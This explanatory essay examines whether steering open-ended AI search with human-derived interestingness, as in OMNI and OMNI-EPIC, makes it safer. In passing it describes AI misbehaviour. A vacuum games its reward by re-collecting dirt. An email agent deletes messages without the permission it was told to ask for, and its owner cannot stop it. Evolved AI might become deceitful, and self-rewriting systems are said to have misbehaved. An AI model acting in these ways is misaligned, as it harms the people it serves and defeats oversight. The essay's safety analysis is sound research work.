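# Does a human sense of what is interesting make open-ended AI search safer, or only more human-biased?

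## What is human-derived interestingness, and why would an AI search need it?

Open-ended search is a process meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal. The standard example from nature is biological evolution, which produced wings and brains over billions of years without having either as a goal. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) build software that also searches without a fixed goal. A typical program invents tasks, trains agents on them, and uses what the agents have learned as the starting point for further tasks. Anything such a process produces, whether a task, a program, a trained agent or a theorem, is called an artifact.

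An open-ended search program never runs out of possible tasks, so it needs a way to choose among them. One way is to use human-derived interestingness, a judgement about what is worth pursuing that comes from human writing or feedback rather than an engineer's formula. Researchers tried formulas first and turned to human judgement because those formulas failed.

### Search without a fixed goal

A home cook who wants a better loaf of bread might score each loaf, change one thing at a time and keep whatever raises the score. Another cook, with no dish in mind, might try something unfamiliar most evenings, write down what came out well and start from those notes the next time. Cabbage that he fermented out of curiosity might, three years later, become the base of a soup he could not have planned because he didn't yet know it was possible. Researchers who study open-ended search would call the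 cabbage a stepping stone, an artifact that is valuable mainly because later discoveries build on it.

Machine learning normally uses what Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call directed search, in which a formula defines the desired result and the algorithm adjusts its parameters to get as close to it as it can. In open-ended search, what the software rewards is less closely tied to what the designer hopes for. The paper calls the hope the ideal objective and the reward the explicit incentive, and it uses evolution to show how much the two can differ. Someone who started evolution in the hope of getting intelligence would have been rewarding only survival and reproduction. Designers of open-ended systems make a similar bet that some creative pressure will eventually produce what they want, among many other things.

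They accept such odds because nobody can reliably tell early on which ideas will matter. For many years AI researchers did not know whether deep neural networks, the basis of today's systems, would turn out to be important, so a search that kept only proven ideas would have dropped them.

### What goes wrong with formulas for curiosity

The oldest formula, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, rewards surprise. An agent uses a model of its world to predict what it will observe next, and receives a reward equal to the size of its error. Familiar places yield small errors and little reward, so the agent has an incentive to move to places it has yet to learn. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, with no other reward. In 70 to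 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the software encoded the screen, the curious agents scored more points than agents that acted at random. The researchers credit part of this success to the games' designers, who arrange levels to lead players on. The games therefore already contained some human judgement about what is worth doing next.

The formula also has a well-known flaw, the noisy-TV problem. If an agent finds a television showing random static, it can never learn to predict what comes next, so the error never shrinks and the agent stays there, collecting reward. A coin it could keep flipping would have the same effect. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze with nine rooms and a reward in the last. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action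 that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in longer runs.

Prediction error is a misleading guide to exploration because only one of its causes, a shortage of examples, is a good reason to explore. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards, Storkey and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes: too few examples of a situation, real randomness in the world, missing information or a model too simple for the job, and a training procedure that fails to find the best model available.

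Early fixes tried to filter out the noise. One limited the predictions to things that the agent can affect, which works unless the agent can control the noise, for example with a TV remote, as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) recount in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*. Another, which Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, rewards improvement in prediction instead of error. The agent can't get better at predicting static, so in principle static produces no reward.

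In practice that signal is unreliable. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested it in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps they measured how badly each agent's model predicted the learnable half. An agent that wandered at random had an average error of 2.35, helped by the fact that an open grid is easy to cover by wandering. The agent rewarded for raw error stayed in the random half and ended at 7.11, about what a model would get by guessing grey for every pixel. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions ended at 2.94, still worse than wandering. Bhaskara and Wang's remedy trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain once learning is over, and subtracts that estimate from the reward. It reached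 1.86. This is a toy setting, but the result suggests that noise is a problem engineering can solve.

A common modern measure of interestingness is learning progress, the recent change in how often an agent succeeds at a task. The software keeps two running averages of the success rate, one quick to respond and one slow, and measures the gap between them. There is no gap for tasks the agent always fails or has mastered, and a large one for tasks it is just beginning to manage. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of the gap in either direction, so the agent also practises skills it is losing.

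Learning progress steers an agent away from static and from hopeless tasks, but it doesn't stop an agent in a kitchen from endlessly learning slightly different ways to lay out the silverware. The score stays high because every arrangement is new and learnable. More generally, a search that is rewarded for difference will find trivial ways to produce it. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written formulas for interest have consistently failed in similar ways, and they connect this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

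### A definition that depends on an observer

Someone has to decide that all the silverware arrangements are much the same. The formal definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives that role to an observer. A system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. The observer O, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, sees them as they arrive and keeps a statistical model for predicting later ones. The observer's loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how badly the model built from the first t artifacts predicts artifact T. The system is open-ended for this observer if it is both novel and learnable.

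Novelty concerns an observer whose knowledge is frozen at time t. However far ahead one looks, some still later artifact must be harder for that observer to predict:

for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability concerns an observer who keeps watching. A longer history must make any given future artifact easier to predict:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

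E stands for the average over any randomness in the artifacts. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper makes the later ones easier to predict.

The definition needs both novelty and learnability, as two versions of the noisy television show. In the first, the static comes from one unchanging source. Once the observer has learned how often each pixel takes each value, there is nothing more to learn. Individual frames are still unpredictable, but later frames are no harder to predict, on average, than earlier ones, so the novelty condition isn't met. In the second, someone keeps switching the set to channels picked at random, each with its own unrelated kind of static. A new channel may be unlike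 anything before it, so novelty can continue. But watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the loss does not fall with experience and the learnability condition isn't met.

Interest enters the two formulas implicitly, through the loss function ℓ, because an observer has to decide which features of an artifact count when scoring a prediction. The research student, for example, ignores a paper's font and looks closely at a new method. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss function without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's output, make up its own sequence, and declare the system open-ended on that basis.

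Under this definition, whether the silverware qualifies depends on what ℓ counts. Suppose the table becomes a little more elaborate each day by a rule that builds on the day before. If ℓ counts the exact position of every fork, the sequence could pass both tests. If ℓ counts only whether people can sit down and eat, the sequence stops being novel after the first evening. The definition excludes static for any observer, but whether it excludes trivial changes depends on the observer's taste.

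Observers also differ in ability. A mouse watching a machine design aircraft would find the designs novel but learn nothing from them. An aerospace engineering student would find them both novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aircraft would understand every design and be surprised by none. Hughes and colleagues treat human observers as the most important, for reasons of both usefulness and safety. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended.

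### Borrowing a human judge

If interest depends on an observer, and humans are the observers who count, the most direct approach is to have people judge every candidate task, but an automated search produces far too many. Zhang and colleagues proposed using a foundation model instead, which is a large model trained on broad, mostly human-made data, here usually a language model. People constantly write about what they find exciting or dull, so a model trained on their writing should have picked up much of their taste. The researchers call the model they use for this a model of interestingness. By an interesting task they mean, roughly, one that is worth learning and sufficiently new. They don't define it more tightly because, they argue, people recognise the quality without being able to spell it out. Their system, OMNI, combines the model's judgments with learning progress to choose what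 an agent practises next.

In terms of the formal definition, the foundation model acts as what Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer. It guides the system from inside towards artifacts that the real observer outside would find new and learnable. Human anchoring is a short name for steering a search by judgements of interest learned from human data or feedback.

### Two theses and four senses of "safer"

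According to the safety thesis, human anchoring makes a search safer than a formula would, because it keeps the search near things that people understand and value. Hughes and colleagues come close to this view when they write that open-ended systems need guidance towards knowledge that humanity can understand and benefit from, and that foundation models can help supply that guidance.

The bias thesis holds that anchoring mostly copies human blind spots, meaning areas of possible tasks or ideas that matter but that a judge of interestingness overlooks. Some accounts of curiosity, such as Schmidhuber's idea of compression progress (roughly, the pleasure of finding a shorter description of what one has seen), appear to identify something worth pursuing for any intelligent being. A related philosophical objection is that an AI that learns what is interesting from human text seems to give up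 this claim to universal value. Both theses could be true, and a search might well be safer and more human-biased for the same reason.

Writers on open-ended AI use "safer" to mean at least four different things, and the safety thesis is a stronger or weaker claim depending on which one is meant.

In the plainest sense, a safer search produces fewer harmful artifacts. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a future artifact acceptably safe at a given time if its expected harm, based on what the observer knows then, is no more than some threshold. Meeting this standard at one time does not guarantee meeting it later. A system that makes scientific discoveries may produce many benign ones and then one that makes a dangerous biological agent possible. The better the system is at producing novelty, the less its early artifacts reveal about later ones.

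Others mean artifacts that people can understand. Hughes and colleagues argue that overseers cannot direct a system in an informed way if they cannot follow what it produces. They add that such a system would also stop being open-ended for human observers, because it would no longer be learnable to them. But an artifact that people understand can still be harmful, such as clear instructions for making a poison.

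If the search produces agents that learn, "safer" may mean agents with humane goals. Ecoffet and colleagues call an agent's own drives its agent incentives, and point out that these can drift from what the search rewarded. Evolution, for example, rewarded reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this drift largely fortunate, because a being that cared only about reproducing would see love, justice and much else that people value as waste. An artificial agent could drift in a worse direction, even if people would have found every task in its training interesting.

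Finally, "safer" can mean that people can notice when the search goes wrong and redirect or stop it. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent, not yet fully open-ended but a step in that direction, that was managing a real email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting messages, and the owner could not stop it remotely. A better sense of which tasks are interesting would not have let the owner stop it.

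## How does a model of interestingness steer a search, and what did the experiments show?

In the basic version of OMNI, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a language model only labels tasks as interesting or boring, and the labels change how often the agent practises each task. OMNI's language model does not control the agent or provide its rewards.

### From test scores to a training schedule

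The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft in which an agent gathers wood, stone and ore and makes tools from them. Each task is a short instruction, such as "collect wood" or "make stone pickaxe", and completing it earns a reward of 1. Training starts with every task equally likely. At regular intervals, the program tests the agent on every task and recalculates the probabilities.

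It begins with learning progress. Agents complete some tasks by luck, so the program first corrects each success rate for chance. If the agent succeeds at a rate s and an agent acting at random succeeds at a rate r, the corrected rate is (s − r)/(1 − r). An agent that manages a task 40 per cent of the time, where random actions manage it 20 per cent of the time, gets a corrected rate of 0.25. The program feeds these rates into the quick and slow running averages described earlier, then passes both averages through a function that stretches differences near zero:

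f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

Learning progress is the gap between the two results. If the slow average is 0 and the quick average is 0.1, the gap between the results is 0.5. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.9, it is about 0.015. An agent's first successes at a hard task therefore count over thirty times as much as an equal gain on a task it has nearly mastered.

Next, the program puts the task with the highest success rate into an "interesting" set and prompts a language model (GPT-3 in the Crafter tests) to label which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do it. If the top task is "collect wood", the model should label everything from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring. The most successful task still without a label, perhaps "place table", then joins the interesting set, and the program repeats the process until every task has a label. In practice,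 "boring" mostly means too similar to a task already in the interesting set.

The prompt also gives the model the player's goal, which is to learn as many different skills as possible, and three worked examples with answers that the researchers wrote. In the first example, the player can collect wood, and the researchers labeled "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting and "make stone sword" as interesting.

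Finally, the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The agent trains on tasks drawn with these probabilities until the next round of testing.

### What a factor of 0.001 does

For the Crafter test, Zhang and colleagues took 15 tasks they considered interesting and added two sets of distractions. One set had 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood". The other had 1,023 tasks that stood for things far beyond the agent's ability, and the program assumed that the agent always failed at them.

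If the agent practised all 1,128 tasks equally often, the interesting ones would take up 15/1,128 of its training, or 1.3 per cent. Weighting tasks by learning progress removes the 1,023 hopeless ones. If the other 105 all show equal progress, the interesting ones get 15/105 of the training, or 14 per cent. With the filter, each interesting task keeps a weight of 1 and the 90 boring tasks have a combined weight of 0.09, so the interesting ones get 15/15.09, or 99.4 per cent. The actual shares differed from these figures because tasks don't all progress at the same rate and the program rescales the progress scores before using them as weights.

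If the model labels a valuable task as boring, the agent practises it about a thousandth as often as it should, because an interesting task comes up about once in 15 practice sessions and a boring one about once in 15,000. The error can also reinforce itself. A task that the agent hardly ever practises will show little change in success, so its learning progress falls too, unless practice on other tasks happens to help. The program gets new labels from the model at every round of testing, but they may well be the same.

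Zhang and colleagues found an error of this kind when they added synonyms to the list, such as "gather wood" alongside "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, which would be right for a person, but this agent knew no English and had to learn that the two instructions meant the same thing. With GPT-3's labels, the agent learned 307 tasks in total, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 when the researchers supplied the correct labels by hand. The errors had less effect on the tasks that the researchers counted as interesting. The agent learned 66 of those with either set of labels, though its average success rate was 56 per cent with GPT-3's and 62 per cent with the correct ones.

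Adding a note to the prompt about the agent's lack of language fixed the problem and brought the total to 393. GPT-3 is an old model, and a current one might not need the note. Still, the researchers could see the problem because they had a list of correct labels to compare with, which nobody has in a search that invents its own tasks.

### Results in three simulated worlds

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with two simpler schedules, one that gave every task an equal chance and one that used learning progress alone. The table shows the median number of tasks learned across ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20 per cent in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60 per cent in AI2-THOR.

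| World | Possible tasks | Equal chances | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 1,128, of which 105 learnable | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Of the 15 interesting tasks in Crafter, agents learned 3 with equal chances, 9 with learning progress and 14 with OMNI. OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks than the others did, despite practicing them very little. The likely reason is that an agent that is good at collecting wood has already learned most of what it needs to collect several pieces.

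BabyAI is a grid of small rooms where the agent follows instructions, such as picking up a ball or opening a door, in chains of up to five. Most of the chains were too hard for every agent. OMNI doubled the number of tasks learned, but its average success rate over the whole set was only 0.75 per cent, compared with 0.59 per cent for learning progress alone.

AI2-THOR is a realistic three-dimensional kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, so the method had to change. The program gave GPT-4 the tasks the agent could and couldn't do. GPT-4 then suggested three new ones, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote code describing the kitchen state that would count as success. The agent's lead of 13 tasks to 2 is weak evidence that choosing interesting tasks helped, because the agents in the comparison groups trained on randomly generated tasks, which could require up to ten kitchen states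 in a row and were usually too difficult. GPT-4 had instructions to suggest tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. The result shows that a language model can choose tasks at a suitable level, which may account for the whole gap.

### Whose judgement did the model match?

For Crafter and BabyAI, Zhang and colleagues also built an "oracle" that always gives the label they consider correct. Agents did almost as well with the language model as with the oracle, and the difference was reliable in only one of the statistical comparisons. The researchers take this as a sign that the model captures key aspects of what people find interesting.

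That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The researchers had fixed the correct answers in advance. In Crafter, the oracle's interesting tasks were the game's 22 standard tasks minus those to do with survival, which left 15. In BabyAI, they were the tasks with a single instruction. The researchers didn't ask other people which tasks they found interesting. The near-match shows that a language model could reproduce the researchers' list when given worked examples that illustrated the rule behind it.

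Another experiment in the paper suggests that the main Crafter test needed very little judgement. The researchers replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each task description into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions are close together. The program labelled a task boring if it fell into the same cluster as one already in the interesting set. This worked as well as GPT-3 when the only boring tasks were numerical repeats.

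The simpler judge fell behind when the researchers added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". A long compound sentence looks very different from "collect wood", while "collect coal" looks almost the same, so comparing the wording overrates the novelty of the compound task and underrates that of collecting coal. GPT-3 did much better, and OMNI's agents learned 96 tasks in this version of the test, compared with 101 for the oracle and 67 for learning progress alone. This is the paper's best evidence that a language model adds something a simple formula lacks. GPT-3 could apparently identify redundant tasks, such as doing two familiar things in a row, which teaches an agent little. But the Crafter tests barely cover the harder part of taste, which is telling a worthwhile new task from a pointless new one, because all of their boring tasks were variations on the interesting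 ones.

### Writing new worlds as code

OMNI could choose or suggest tasks only within a world that someone had already built. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed much of that restriction by having language models write the worlds as well. It works inside a physics simulator and trains a small wheeled robot that can drive, turn and jump.

The program keeps an archive of every task the robot has learned or failed to learn. The archive starts with descriptions of three tasks: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. To invent a new task, the program picks an archived one at random and gathers the most similar successes and failures, up to five of each. A language model (Claude 3 Opus) reads these and describes a new task that should be both learnable and interesting. The successes give the model tasks to build on, and the failures show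 what is still too hard. The model then writes the code for the new world, including the rewards, the conditions that end an attempt and a test for success. If the code doesn't run, the program sends the error message back to the model, which can try again up to five times.

Before training starts, a second language model (GPT-4o) compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interesting. Faldor and colleagues added this check because the first model sees only a small part of the archive, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one. They compare the check to a researcher searching the literature to see whether an idea is new. The standard is fairly loose, since a task passes if it meets any one of several conditions, such as being novel, useful according to humans, or fun to watch.

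If the task passes, the robot trains on it, starting from the skills it acquired on the most similar task it has learned. In a set of runs, robots that started this way learned a median of 63 per cent of the tasks, compared with 37 per cent when they started from nothing. When the robot fails, the program can revise the task, for instance by removing some obstacles. If the robot still fails, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

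To see what the program would invent over a longer period, Faldor and colleagues ran it for 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming that every task would be solved. From its three starting points, it invented tasks such as clearing up a construction site, searching a two-storey building for a person, and setting and clearing tables in a busy restaurant. The real robot couldn't do many of these tasks, because it can push things but can't pick them up.

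They also measured how varied the tasks were. They converted each task's description and code into numbers with an embedding model, reduced the numbers to a position on a flat map, and counted how many squares of a grid contained at least one task. The full system filled significantly more squares than a version without the archive, and more than a version that never asked for interesting tasks and skipped the second check. But each version had only three runs, and in shorter runs with real training the differences were not always significant. The measure also records only how far apart the tasks lie, and a search can spread out widely without finding anything worthwhile.

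Asking only for interesting tasks was not enough. In one test, the researchers removed every mention of learnability from the prompt, and the robot learned none of the resulting tasks. In a comparable run with the full prompt, it learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected one more as uninteresting.

### A score with a language model inside it

Counting squares doesn't measure whether the system keeps making progress, so Faldor and colleagues adapted a measure from earlier work. The original counts new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that it later solved. The new version counts only those that were also interesting compared with the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both reduced versions over five runs, and its score was still rising when the runs ended. The researchers call this the field's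 best result so far.

But a language model decided whether the third condition was met. One model was told to propose interesting tasks, a second filtered them for interest, and the score depended on a similar judgment. Unsurprisingly, every task the full system learned met the condition, so the condition provided no independent check. OMNI-EPIC also did better on the original measure, which has no such condition. This is stronger evidence that the archive and the judge help a system keep finding tasks it can learn.

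People took part in only one of the paper's tests. Fifty participants watched videos of the robot and decided whether it had completed its task, and their answers agreed with the automatic success test 72.7 per cent of the time. Participants did not say whether a task was interesting or worth learning, so the figure does not measure human approval of the tasks the system chose.

None of these experiments measured safety in any of the senses set out earlier. Zhang and colleagues describe the safe use of open-ended algorithms as an open research question, and suggest updating the judge with human or AI feedback as one possible approach. Faldor and colleagues added a line to the prompt asking for designs that do no harm to people and fit human values. This line is separate from the instructions about interest, so they evidently did not rely on interest alone to keep tasks harmless. They did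 not test whether the line made any difference, and a toy robot in a simulator could have done little harm without it.

### Later systems with a similar judge

Intelligent Go-Explore, a 2024 system from the same laboratory as OMNI-EPIC, uses the same kind of judgement to pursue a fixed goal, such as winning a text-based game. It saves situations the player has reached and uses GPT-4 to choose a promising one to return to, pick the next actions, and decide whether the result is new enough to save. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, it won 22 of 25 rounds of a coin-collecting game in which four other methods won none. The other methods had no archive of saved situations, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the model's judgement. Cong Lu, a co-author, told Science News that open-endedness is among the most dangerous areas of machine learning, because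 nothing guarantees that an open-ended search will keep to safe ideas.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025) uses the search to test a model instead of training an agent. One language model, called the scientist, invents families of tasks for another model to attempt, and discards any that are not "interestingly new" compared with the most similar ones in an archive. Tasks that the second model consistently solves are recorded as capabilities, and those it consistently fails as failure modes. This bears more directly on safety than anything in OMNI, because the search produces a record of what a model can and can't do. It also makes the scientist's omissions more serious, because a dangerous ability that it didn't judge interesting would be missing from the record.

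*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) keeps OMNI-EPIC's idea of writing worlds as code but gives interest a smaller role. It argues that OMNI-EPIC discovers interesting behaviours in isolation. Its system, DiCode, arranges worlds in a sequence so that each helps the agent bridge a gap between what it can do and what the larger world demands. A new task therefore matters mainly for what it prepares the agent to do later.

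Programs that produce research ideas and mathematics also have to choose among their candidates. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) surveys how they do this. Some use a language model to judge candidates, as OMNI does. Lu and colleagues' 2024 research agent judges its own ideas this way, and Moonshine, a 2026 system that generates mathematical conjectures, uses critic agents. Others have returned to formulas. One 2026 system favours theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, and two others, from 2024 and 2025, favour conjectures that the program can only just prove. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) have their program search for its own measure of interestingness, which they assess by how well it produces new mathematical concepts.

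Gangloff criticizes OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and the research agents for relying on a model's judgment of what is interesting without comparing it with what people select.

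## Why might a human sense of the interesting make open-ended search safer?

The case for human anchoring starts from what could go wrong without it. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed using automated search to produce general AI. Researchers would write a program, called an AI-generating algorithm, that invents network designs, learning methods and training environments until it produces something as clever as a person. Clune thinks this may be the fastest route to general AI, but he also thinks it is more dangerous than building one by hand, part by part.

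One reason is that open-ended search is hard to control. Engineers who assemble a machine piece by piece have some idea of what each piece does, while someone who runs an AI-generating algorithm sets the starting conditions and waits. The values of the resulting AI are therefore less likely to match ours. Worse, the set-ups most likely to succeed may also produce the most dangerous values. Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence, and it worked through brutal competition. A researcher who copied those conditions might get a violent, jealous and deceitful AI, because such traits helped its ancestors win. This could happen by accident if the researcher didn't see what the rewards encouraged. And if competition were faster, or people believed it was, some groups would have a motive to use it despite the danger.

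Clune also worries that a system that had done little of interest might suddenly advance rapidly once someone added a missing ingredient, and that the researchers might not realise until afterwards. He thinks the result would probably be a huge black box. He concedes that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to interpret that the extra opacity might not matter in the end, but he wants people to understand a powerful AI at about the time it first appears, not years later.

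A judge of what is interesting can't do much about a sudden take-off. It might help with problems of control, values and opacity, but how much depends on where in the process things go wrong.

### Where a search can go wrong

Problems can arise at any of the three levels that Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish: the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives of the search, and the incentives of the agents it produces.

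A designer who wants general AI presumably wants it without a catastrophe, even if nobody mentions safety. But the search's rewards may leave safety out, just as evolution rewards survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection with kindness. A system can then earn high rewards without doing what its designer wanted. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag so that it can collect the same dirt again and again.

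The agents' own drives can also cause trouble in an environment different from the one that shaped them. Hunger kept people's ancestors alive when food was scarce, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries today, obesity and drug addiction kill more people than starvation does.

A model of interestingness is one of the explicit incentives. In OMNI, it changes which tasks an agent practises. If it chooses well, the software's rewards come closer to what the designers hoped for, but it doesn't directly influence the agent's goals. In Crafter, OMNI's agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting wood whether or not the language model judged the task interesting, and it never receives that judgment. An agent trained on well-chosen tasks could still develop bad goals.

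### Who says it would be safer?

Researchers who build AI judges of what is interesting mostly recommend them for reasons other than safety. Zhang and colleagues present OMNI as a way to speed up open-ended learning and keep it from spending time on pointless tasks. They open their paper by saying that more powerful AI would bring tremendous gains, provided people can solve the problems of AI safety and existential risk, but they don't offer the judge as the solution.

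Two of OMNI's designers, Clune and Joel Lehman, had earlier written the safety paper with Ecoffet. It calls human input "one hope" for making open-ended search safer. People could choose which products survive, change the incentives while the search runs, stop an agent that is about to cause harm, or breed the results further. Because people can't watch everything, the paper suggests testing whether a model trained on human preferences could guide the search for them. OMNI comes close to this test, but its experiments measured learning, not safety.

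Hughes and colleagues make a stronger connection. They want foundation models to help steer open-ended systems towards knowledge that benefits people, but they list how to guide such systems among the unsolved problems.

These papers suggest four reasons to expect a safety benefit. A search guided by a human sense of the interesting should stay in regions that people recognise. People should be able to understand what the search produces, and so oversee it. A judgement that a task is worthwhile should carry some information about human values. And people should be able to correct the judge when it is wrong.

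### Familiar ground can be dangerous

Nothing in particular keeps a search that follows a formula close to what people know. Clune describes an experiment in which one neural network generated training images for another. People would not recognise the images as anything, yet the second network learned from them to read real handwritten digits, four times faster than it learned from real examples. If tasks are judged only by how much an agent learns from them, the best ones may make no sense to the people overseeing the search.

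Clune considered it a major open question how to keep generated environments interesting to us and relevant to our world. He suggested limiting them to simulations of our own physics, or giving the generator internet access so it could draw on videos, textbooks and existing tests. Using a judge trained on human writing is another way to do this. When OMNI-EPIC generates a busy restaurant with tables to clear, an overseer can at least see what the robot is supposed to do.

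It also helps to judge tasks before training on them. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the problem of "selective discovery", which means finding the good products of a search without ever trying the catastrophic ones. For example, a robot developer might want never to run a controller that makes the robot smash itself. OMNI-EPIC's second language model reads each new task before training begins, early enough to stop a dangerous one. But the model would have to check for danger, and a prompt to judge whether a task is interesting doesn't include that instruction.

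Interesting ideas are often dangerous too. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that both want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists follow every intellectual interest and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what each scientist works on and who may know the results. The controlled society seems too narrow to make much progress, while the free one may well discover better biological or nuclear weapons along the way. Ecoffet and colleagues use the comparison to show that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation for the most benefit and the least risk. It is also a good argument against relying on human interest for safety. Human curiosity steers the free society directly, with no language model in between, and that society would still share any weapons research it produced.

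Anchoring a search to a human sense of the interesting probably makes it less likely to produce alien or meaningless results. I don't expect anchoring to make recognisable harms less likely, and it could make them more likely if the judge rates dangerous subjects as interesting.

### Can people follow what comes out?

Overseers have to be able to follow what a search produces, but an example from Hughes and colleagues shows that this doesn't always require a judge of interest. AlphaGo, a program that improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, found winning moves that human professionals would hardly ever have chosen. People can still learn from studying its play and do better against it. Hughes and colleagues attribute this largely to humans having invented the game. The choice of Go, rather than AlphaGo's reward for winning, tied the search to something humans already understood.

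Understanding a task also doesn't mean understanding the agent that performs it. "Clear the tables" is a plain instruction, but the network that has learned to do it is a large set of numbers. Ecoffet and colleagues note that methods for interpreting such networks often need a lot of manual work and suit only particular designs, so they could fail on networks from a search that invents its own designs. Hughes and colleagues consider automating the work, but point out that an explainer able to keep up with an endlessly inventive system would have to be able to explain anything. Their alternative is to build systems that teach their observers as they go. Choosing familiar tasks doesn't provide an automated explainer or a system that teaches its observers.

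A model that judges what is interesting seems more useful for directing people's attention. Hughes and colleagues say that a well-guided system must actively point its users to unexpected and possibly important artifacts. If a search produces ten thousand artifacts a day and its overseers have time for fifty, something has to pick the fifty. A model that predicts fairly well what people find surprising would do this better than a formula for novelty, which might pick fifty samples of random noise. The overseers would still not see anything the model wrongly rated as dull.

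### What the agents end up wanting

When a language model rates slicing a potato as more interesting than a random sequence of kitchen movements, it is drawing on text by people who cook and eat. Clune suggests that training on tasks taken from human data might make an AI better at solving our problems and understanding us. But even if what people find interesting matches what they value fairly closely, the agent could learn a great deal about human values from its tasks without adopting any of them, just as a con artist can understand a victim's values without sharing them.

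Ecoffet and colleagues make a similar point with the orthogonality thesis, the view that an agent's capability and its goals can vary independently. The standard illustration is a superintelligent machine that turns the planet into paperclips, and could do so even if it understood that paperclips are trivial.

The content of training can still affect safety. Clune worries that environments could reward brutal competition, and a judge that chose bridge-building tasks over fights to the death would remove one source of pressure towards cruelty. Asking the judge for interesting tasks doesn't guarantee that choice, because people find battles interesting too.

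A human sense of the interesting may make search safer indirectly. Clune expects some groups to choose ruthless competition between agents if it gets them to general AI sooner. If judging what is interesting speeds up learning in large systems, as it did in OMNI's small worlds, a gentler method could keep pace and those groups would be less tempted. This is speculative, because Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with random choice and learning progress, not with competition.

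Ecoffet and colleagues consider it largely fortunate that people drifted from what evolution rewarded, and they are unsure whether designers should even try to keep an agent's goals fixed. They conclude that open-ended search may be fundamentally in tension with safety methods that bind an agent to a chosen objective. They suggest that whether artificial agents would come to respect people through reasoning may depend on how human morality evolved and on whether there are objective moral truths. Choosing better training tasks would not settle either question.

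### Correcting the judge

A sentence in plain English may be enough to correct a language model, whereas people correcting a formula first have to work out which term is causing the trouble. For larger errors, Zhang and colleagues propose open-endedness with human feedback, in which people assess the model's choices and researchers retrain it on those assessments as often as necessary. They expect this to be needed because any model is likely to show faults once a search starts optimising for what it judges interesting.

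Correcting the judge changes which tasks come next but doesn't undo what an agent has already learned from the bad ones. Ecoffet and colleagues offer mixed evidence from animals on the chances of repairing the agents themselves. People bred wolves into dogs and tamed foxes in only 30 generations of breeding. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia wreaked havoc without reducing the problem they were supposed to solve.

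The fox breeders could choose the parents of each generation, but nobody could do that for the toads once they were loose. If the comparison carries over to software, a search stays correctable mainly because its operators keep control of what it produces. Good taste in the judge would not make up for losing that control. Sheth and colleagues warn that a search that is safe now can drift later, so one successful correction would not be enough either.

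### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Several research groups have built systems that rewrite themselves or set their own tasks, and some of these have misbehaved. The systems show what can happen at each of Ecoffet and colleagues' levels, although few used anything like a judge of what is interesting.

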